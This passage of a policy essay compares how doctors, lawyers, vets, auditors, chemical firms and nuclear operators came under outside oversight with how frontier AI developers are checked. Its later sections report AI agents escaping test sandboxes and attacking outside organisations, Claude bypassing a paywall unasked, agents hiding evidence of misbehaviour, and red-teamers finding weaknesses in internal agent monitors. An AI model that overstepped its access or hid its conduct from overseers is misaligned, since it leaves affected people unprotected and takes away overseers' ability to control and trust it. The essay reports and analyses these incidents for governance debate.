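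Average vet prices rose by 63 percent between 2016 and 2023, while prices for services in general rose by 32 percent, so a visit to the vet became almost a quarter more expensive relative to other services. Fewer than 40 percent of practices showed any prices on their websites, and fewer than half of the large groups' customers knew that their practice belonged to a chain. The authority estimated that owners had overpaid by about £1 billion in five years, or £200 million a year, which is only about 3 percent of a £6.7 billion market. Vaarten and colleagues point out that corporate ownership can also bring specialists and better equipment, so some of the extra spending probably bought better treatment.

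The harm did not come mainly from vets breaking their profession's rules. The CMA's *Reform of the Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966*, its advice to the government, blames the law for leaving out businesses and for limiting the RCVS to cases that warrant severe sanctions. It adds that the RCVS both leads and regulates the profession, without enough separation between the two. The RCVS (2026) welcomed the government's plans for a new Act, which it said contained many changes it had long recommended. This fits Rollin's bargain poorly, because the profession's regulator had asked for wider powers and Parliament had not provided them.

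By early December 2026 the competition authority's measures had become law but hardly any had taken effect. The timetable in the CMA's *Veterinary services for household pets* gives 22 September as the date of the main order and 23 December as the date the first measures apply to larger businesses. Practices will have to publish price lists, disclose their ownership and give a written estimate for any non-emergency treatment likely to cost £500 or more. The order also caps the fee for a written prescription at £21 for the first medicine and requires businesses to have written policies that leave vets free to give impartial advice.

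The new Act is further off. In its July policy paper, the government promised a Bill when parliamentary time allows but gave no date. Every veterinary business would need a licence and a named person responsible for standards, and inspectors could enter the premises. A board of six veterinary professionals and six lay members, all appointed rather than elected, would run the regulator. An independent body would oversee the regulator, much as the Professional Standards Authority oversees the GMC.

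Defra and the competition authority still disagree about how far to separate the RCVS's two roles. The authority would prefer to split them between separate organisations and, failing that, wants the regulatory side to have its own board. Defra proposes one board above both. Under Defra's plan, vets would keep a combination of roles that lawyers had to give up in 2007.

Sharma's plan would license AI engineers but not their employers, leaving the same gap as the 1966 Act does for vets. Vets can already face negligence claims, but the competition authority still found that commercial pressure could compromise their advice. Defra's answer is to license both the professionals and the businesses.

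### American auditors after Enron

Since the 1930s US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish audited accounts. The government left auditors largely to write their own auditing standards and, from the late 1970s, to check each other. Every three years one accounting firm reviewed another's work. The largest firms mostly reviewed each other, and none of them ever failed a review. A Public Oversight Board oversaw these reviews, but the accountants' professional association funded the board. In 2000 the association's section for large firms refused to fund special reviews of whether auditors were independent of their clients.

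The energy company Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether Enron was too risky a client and decided to keep it. By then short sellers had begun to bet against the company, and in March the journalist Bethany McLean publicly questioned its accounts. In November Enron admitted it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. A month later another large accounting firm, Deloitte, gave Andersen a clean peer review.

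In June 2002 internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, uncovered a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. Five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had passed the Senate by 99 to 0 and the House by 423 to 3. The Act ended the profession's control over the auditing of public companies and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation whose five board members the SEC appoints. Only two may be accountants. The board writes the auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

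PCAOB inspectors have found much more wrong than the peer reviewers did. They found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. They deliberately pick risky audits, so these figures overstate how common bad audits are. Peer reviewers also judged a firm's whole system rather than single audits. Still, they never failed a large firm, and it is hard to believe they were looking very closely. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that audit quality had continued to improve in the 2025 inspections.

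Firms have also tried to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017 senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees the firm had hired. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Hassabis's proposed standards body would keep its tests secret from AI developers, who might be tempted to obtain them in the same way, especially if they hired the body's former staff.

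The board has come close to losing its independence altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The vote was 215 to 214 (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). In June the Senate's parliamentarian decided that the measure did not belong in a budget bill and would need 60 votes (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, 2025), which its supporters did not have.

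The SEC has since changed the board without new legislation. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026) reports that the SEC removed four of the five members. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). In June the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026), and in August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board is still at work, however, and in November Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (2026) reported that it had set up five specialised enforcement units.

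None of this has returned peer review of public-company audits to the accountants, and even the House bill would have moved the board's work to another public body. But Congress created the board almost unanimously, and 23 years later a majority of the House voted to close it. Rollin described how a profession loses its freedom but not what happens once the public stops paying attention. After most voters had forgotten Enron, the audit firms still had strong reasons to care how the board treated them.

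### Who noticed, and how long it took

| | Who exposed the failure | When it became widely known | When the main reforms took effect | What the profession kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British doctors | An anaesthetist, and a victim's daughter | 1998 | 2003 to 2012 | Half the seats on the GMC's council |
| English and Welsh lawyers | Clients whose complaints went unanswered | Late 1990s | 2010 | A minority of seats on their regulators' boards |
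| British vets | Pet owners with large bills | 2023 | From December 2026; no date for a new Act | Half the seats on the planned board |
| American auditors | Short sellers, a journalist and company insiders | 2001 | 2003 | Two of the five seats on the board |

Rollin's "we will know" proved true in all four cases, but who knew first depended on the kind of failure. Clients can tell when their letters go unanswered, and pet owners can see what they are charged, but ordinary people could not judge a heart surgeon's death rate or Enron's partnerships. Those failures came out because somebody had both the expertise to recognise them and a reason to look. Bolsin had to watch the operations, and the short sellers stood to make money if they were right. Woodruff happened to be a lawyer, and Shipman might have gone on killing for years if his forgery had been more careful.

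The table probably makes outsiders seem more observant than they are, because it can include only failures that someone exposed. *A call for scrutiny of the veterinary profession* (McCulloch, 2026) describes a failure that has attracted fairly little attention. Pigs kept in poor conditions bite each other's tails, so farmers cut the tails off. UK law forbids farmers to do this routinely and allows it only as an exception certified by a vet, but about 80 percent of British pigs have their tails cut off.

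McCulloch, a vet, argues that journalists, politicians and campaign groups defer to vets on farming policy in a way that they no longer defer to doctors. He says nobody guards the profession, which goes too far, since the government acknowledged the scale of tail docking in its 2025 animal welfare strategy and the competition authority spent two and a half years investigating vets. But that inquiry, the largest investigation of British vets in a generation, covered household pets and was mainly about prices, which owners had complained about. Rollin's career-long aim of getting vets to put animals first was not its main subject.

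Regulation followed failure for doctors, lawyers and auditors, though seldom quickly and not after every failure. Andersen paid a $7 million penalty in June 2001 over its audits of the waste company Waste Management, but Congress left peer review alone until the following year, after two enormous bankruptcies had cost millions of people some of their savings. For vets, the main cause of regulation was a change in who owned the practices, and the law took more than two decades to begin adapting.

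### How blunt the new rules were

In Britain outsiders mostly took the time to understand the work before regulating it. Kennedy and Smith each spent years on their inquiries. The competition authority appointed a panel of four vets and two veterinary nurses to advise it, and Defra worked out its proposals with the RCVS and the British Veterinary Association before consulting the public. The reformers also left most technical judgements to professionals. Doctors still help write the GMC's guidance, and the RCVS will monitor whether practices obey the competition authority's order. Like the laboratory-animal laws that Rollin helped draft, these reforms relied on insiders' knowledge but did not give them the final say.

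The American response to Enron was faster and cruder. Prosecutors charged Andersen as a firm with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. After its conviction in June 2002, it had to stop auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost all of Andersen's 28,000 American employees had gone, and large companies had four big audit firms to choose from instead of five.

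The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made companies assess their controls against false accounting and have their auditors check the assessment. The SEC had predicted an average cost of about $91,000 per company, excluding auditors' fees. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies put the first-year average at $4.4 million, including those fees. The oversight board replaced its first standard for these checks with a simpler one in 2007, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the auditor's check. The early rules were close to what Rollin feared, although the regulators corrected much of the problem within a few years.

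Slower reform had drawbacks too. A review for the GMC counted 28 doctors who had died by suicide or suspected suicide between 2005 and 2013 while under investigation. Many were already ill, so the figure cannot show how many deaths the process caused, but the GMC accepted that it needed to treat doctors more humanely. In June 2026 a committee of MPs warned that lower veterinary fees must not harm rural and farm practices, as FarmingUK's *Farm animal vets at risk from fee reforms, MPs warn* (2026) reports. The British Veterinary Association also objected to a notice about medicines that practices would have to show to clients. The CMA then changed the wording and design considerably, according to the association's *CMA significantly changes client notice following BVA concerns*. A regulator that lacks expertise can avoid some mistakes by publishing a draft and listening to the people who will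 have to follow it.

Many countries never let vets regulate themselves. Vaarten and colleagues found that 15 of 37 European countries, including Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, have no statutory professional body for vets, and the state regulates them directly. They say more study is needed on how effective the different arrangements are, so nobody can yet say which protects animals better. But Danish and Dutch vets still practise a demanding profession, which would be surprising if officials could only regulate it clumsily.

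If outside regulation is usually milder and better informed than Rollin warned, professions have less reason to fear it. Doctors kept half the seats on their council after Bristol and Shipman, and vets can expect to keep half of theirs. If the patient group in the earlier example expected to lose only half of its autonomy, the largest temptation it would resist would fall from 190 to 95. A government can strengthen the threat by promising harsher regulation, but patients and clients would then have to live with it too.

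## Whether the public would learn of failures in time

Rollin told professions that society would know if they failed. He was probably right about ordinary bad doctors, mainly because doctors treat people one at a time. A careless doctor injures one patient after another, and any of them may complain.

Any one injured patient is unlikely to sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that only about 1.5 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. At that rate, a doctor would have to negligently injure 46 patients before the chance of at least one claim reached 50 percent. A doctor who keeps injuring patients will probably face a claim eventually, but many patients may be injured first.

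Patients also have cheaper options than a lawsuit. They can complain to the hospital or the licensing board, or ask another doctor, who has similar training and can examine them too. A dog's owner can see that it still limps and take it to another vet. These signals fail when a death looks natural, as the deaths of Shipman's patients did. They are much more useful if somebody collects them in one place. Since 1990, American hospitals have had to check a national database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions before they let a doctor practise there.

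### Which of these signals exist for AI

| Signal | Doctor or vet | Released AI model | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate cases | Thousands of patients over a career | Millions of users | The company's own projects |
| Visible harm | Usually, though illness can hide it | Often for users, less often for third parties | Only if it reaches someone outside |
| Complaints and lawsuits | Common | Growing quickly | Rare, because few outsiders know the model exists |
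| Second opinion | Another practitioner | Any researcher with an account | Evaluators whom the company invites |

The public should hear fairly quickly about the common failures of a released model. People who think ChatGPT harmed them or a relative have already filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI, and a researcher who doubts a complaint can give the model the same task and see what happens.

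Rare disasters are different, because the public learns almost nothing about a developer from a few years without one. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. The careful developer then has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record after five years, and the careless one has a 90 percent chance. Someone who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless should still put the chance that it is careless at about 48 percent after five clean years. In the earlier model, the probability of detection would stay close to zero until the catastrophe itself.

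Outsiders would need to see carelessness, such as skipped tests, ignored alarms and near misses, before it does harm. Nearly all of that happens inside the companies. A developer may also use a new model for its own research well before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and during that time there are no customers to complain.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has had unusually good access to this hidden part of the work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power,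 staffing and AI use. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than outsiders expect.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

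METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. METR could publish its analysis of benchmark scores, which gave a central estimate of 1.9, but other choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is wide enough for both sceptics and alarmists to cite, and readers could not check the evidence that had persuaded METR.

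Even so, METR was able to include the scores of unreleased models, so the public learned something it could not have worked out alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument very hard to defend.

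*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety framework treats progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August risk report, a periodic account of the dangers of its models, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

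In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. It calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was not false, but it left out the doubt, which was the most useful part for anyone trying to judge how close the company was to the threshold.

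METR had already found problems in the previous risk report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) considered the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a no. This was a small mistake, but a member of the public reading only the summary would have been unlikely to catch it.

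### How independent the outsiders are

In September, before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

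METR then published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. It also took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, so it was far less dependent on Anthropic than Arthur Andersen was on Enron. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

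The terms have also varied from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR could at least tell readers that something was missing and whether its findings depended on it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. These are real improvements, but Anthropic granted them and could probably take them back, whereas the US audit regulator does not need an audit firm's permission to inspect it.

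Outsiders have also tested whether the companies would notice failures themselves. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Hospitals have never had this problem with surgical instruments, although they have had to deal with doctors who falsify records.

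### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A government body disclosed one of the most serious incidents of 2026. On 28 July the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual activity during a routine test of models' hacking abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to an OpenAI model. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, partly because people outside it were suspicious and refused to cooperate.

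The institute told GitHub, the platform involved, and then published its own account. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported it on 6 August, nine days after the discovery. The institute followed with a longer investigation on 23 October. This was much faster than disclosure at the Bristol heart unit, and the institute disclosed a good deal that was unflattering to itself, including that it had allowed internet access without reconsidering the risk as models improved.

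The case is less reassuring about detection. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody at the institute noticed for three days. The institute had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the behaviour was caught only by general security monitoring. The outsiders who refused to cooperate could see that something was wrong, but they had little way of knowing that a government test was behind it. The institute is now checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

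The incident became public without a leak, though, and the body that disclosed it was not selling either model. Developers have disclosed incidents too. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, for example, but Hugging Face could have gone public if OpenAI had kept quiet. Bot Mutiny also lists a smaller case, in which Anthropic confirmed to Axios that Claude had bypassed a paywall, without being asked to, to collect vote counts during an internal project. When an incident stays entirely inside a company, there is no outside victim to reveal it, so outsiders depend on the company to report it.

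### What the law counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It defines these by their results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The British incident apparently produced none of these. It was a near miss, the kind of event the public would need to hear about before a rare disaster.

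The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the duty did not cover the model that broke out of its sandbox. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an agent that escaped from a laboratory test. The European Commission, which is reportedly planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, may interpret the law more broadly than the companies do.

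California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the categories of incident again require death or injury, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

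These reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A few officials in Sacramento would therefore know of failures some time before voters did.

### Warnings from employees

Insiders often exposed professional failures, as Bolsin did at Bristol and the internal auditors did at WorldCom. AI companies have also had many insiders willing to speak. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and warned in a public letter that the world was in peril. Some people warn without leaving, as Evan Hubinger did when he wrote that checking models' aims was getting hard.

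These warnings appear sincere and come from people in a position to know, but they are vague. Bolsin had figures that other doctors could check, whereas a resignation letter about a company's priorities gives outsiders a reason to worry but nothing to investigate. Confidentiality agreements also make it risky for the writer to be more specific.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff not only to keep its information confidential but also to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public. They pointed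 out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting an employee who reasonably believes that a developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no law has been broken. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only if they report to the authorities or to certain people within the company. An engineer on another team who comes across a suppressed test result gets less protection, and so does anyone who talks to a magazine, as Bolsin's colleagues may have done. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but this helps only if the conduct is a breach.

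Whistleblowing also depends on someone witnessing the failure. Dozens of people pass through an operating theatre in a month, but an AI agent can work overnight with nobody watching, and the only record may be a log too long for anyone to read. As models take over more of the work, fewer employees will see failures first-hand.

### Whether openness would help rivals and attackers

Some remedies are fairly obvious. A law could give auditors access to everything, including unreleased models, which METR neither requested nor received. It could protect any employee or contractor who reports a serious danger, whatever their job. It could also require companies to report near misses, including those involving models they use only internally.

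The companies object that safety information can be dangerous. Anthropic says that some of it would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is partly self-interested, but if racing makes developers careless, publishing ways to speed up research would make everyone less safe.

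Auditors can leak as well. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An auditor that held the secrets of several developers would be a much more attractive target than METR is now.

METR has acknowledged that disclosure can give secrets to competitors or discourage developers from looking for risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* describes METR's proposal to share information in tiers. A company might give the most sensitive details only to a government body, share others with outside researchers and publish the rest. Banking supervisors already see much that depositors do not, and Amodei cited them as a precedent when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The difference is that a bank cannot choose its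 supervisor or decide what the supervisor may publish.

A company can therefore keep information from its rivals without keeping it from the state. The need for secrecy from rivals also doesn't explain why the company should have the final say over redactions that benefit it. An official with access to the full text could decide whether publishing a passage would help an attacker or a competitor, or would only embarrass the company. The redactions in METR's report might well survive such a review. For now, the public has only the company's stated reasons and METR's assurance that it has disclosed where the gaps matter.

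The risk that developers will stop looking for problems needs a different remedy. As in Núñez Errázuriz's model, developers have reason to hide near misses if the public treats each one as proof of failure. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar arrangement for AI developers would have to exclude deliberate violations and actual harm, or it would become a way to avoid punishment. It would work best alongside inspections, because a company that reports nothing may not have looked for problems.

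New legislation may not be needed to obtain the evidence that METR has already seen. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

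## Whether the threat of regulation can restrain competing companies

Evidence of a failure puts pressure on AI developers only if they expect somebody to act on it and fear that response more than falling behind a rival. The American chemical and nuclear industries each tried to regulate themselves after a disaster damaged the reputation of every company in the industry, with very different results.

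### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the first decade.

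King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced its members' pollution without penalties to enforce it. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The study used the toxic emissions reports that US plants above a certain size must file every year. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and type.

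When Responsible Care began, its members polluted more than comparable firms, perhaps because companies with poor records had the most to gain from the reputation that membership offered. They then improved more slowly than their competitors. King and Lenox estimate that after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so a member could cite real progress that the programme had not caused.

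It is safest to conclude only that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement. The evidence that it slowed them is weaker, because the gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, and members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. Pollution is also only one part of safety. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent but made accidents less likely, though the size of the reduction depends heavily on the statistical method.

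From 2005 the programme required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results are discouraging for the White House accord, which relies on outside auditors and has no penalties. An auditor can discover that a company has broken its promise, but someone else has to penalise the company for it.

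In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later Tuck School of Business summary of his research, King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and tend to have impartial checks.

### Why nuclear operators policed each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Until then, American reactors had run for a combined 400 years or so without a major accident. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, counts 100 planned plants cancelled afterwards and no new licence for 32 years in the presentation *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011). Utilities already had a reason to cancel reactors, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly. But every operator could see that one plant's mistakes had hurt all of them,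 and Rees named his study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after that predicament.

Since 1975, US law has required all nuclear plant operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. Yet Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that they created no effective body to police each other until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The possibility of having to contribute evidently worried them less than an accident that had already happened. The law also limits what they can lose, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

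In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, including some from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four on preparation and review.

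INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in private and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. Good grades also lowered premiums at the operators' mutual insurer, which would probably have withdrawn cover from a company that left INPO.

Peer pressure still had limits. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. After letters, meetings and further inspections, INPO was still not satisfied that the owner was fixing the problems. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives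 lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

INPO could not have closed the plant alone. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 review by Congress's auditors, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the federal regulator did not routinely use INPO's reports in place of government inspections. Automatic emergency shutdowns did become much rarer across the industry, and the oil-spill commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. But the federal regulator also became stricter after 1979, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

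The government left utilities largely to a voluntary plan for managing coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The Tennessee Valley Authority owned the dam and also ran nuclear plants, which INPO inspected. One failure proves little, but this one happened in its coal ash operations, which had no inspectors from rival companies and no strong regulator.

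Because the operators were hostages of each other, they also had a reason to hide problems. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. INPO also kept its grades from the public, although it told the regulator about serious problems. This differs from Rollin's bargain, in which society itself finds out about problems.

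### What Washington has threatened

The American threat to AI developers is real but erratic. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

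No developer can now assume that the US government is too slow to act. But a threat restrains developers only if they can avoid it by behaving well. Axios attributes both interventions to fears about cyberattacks, and neither company had broken a rule about releases, because there was none. If a careless developer had a 20 percent chance each year of the government restricting its models, and a careful one had a 15 percent chance, care would lower the risk by only 5 percentage points. Care could even raise the risk if officials mostly act on dangers that a developer has found and reported, because a company that tested less would have less to report.

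President Trump's statements have not made the threat of regulation easier to predict. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Two weeks later he announced the self-policing accord, and in early October he set up an AI task force. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

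A developer who reads these statements would reasonably conclude that access to the president matters at least as much as a good safety record. Voters are more consistent. Thomas cites a finding that 80 percent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But they also vote on many other issues, and Congress has not yet turned that opinion into a law that would deter a careless company.

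### What Brussels has threatened

The European threat is more closely tied to how developers behave. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 percent of annual revenue.

The first big test of EU AI regulation concerns the summer's escapes by AI agents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether any of the victims were in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.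 The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act's research exemption covers the escapes, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument prevails, developers will face the threat of penalties for what they do before a release, which is when the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. Otherwise, the threat of European penalties will hardly reach that stage.

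The maximum fine, 3 percent of yearly sales or about eleven days' revenue, is also small compared with what a company could earn by releasing a model early. A company that expected an early release to raise its yearly sales by 5 percent could pay the full fine and still take in more money than if it had waited. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, but the Commission has not yet used that power against a frontier model, and European businesses that rely on the model would object.

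### Why developers keep racing

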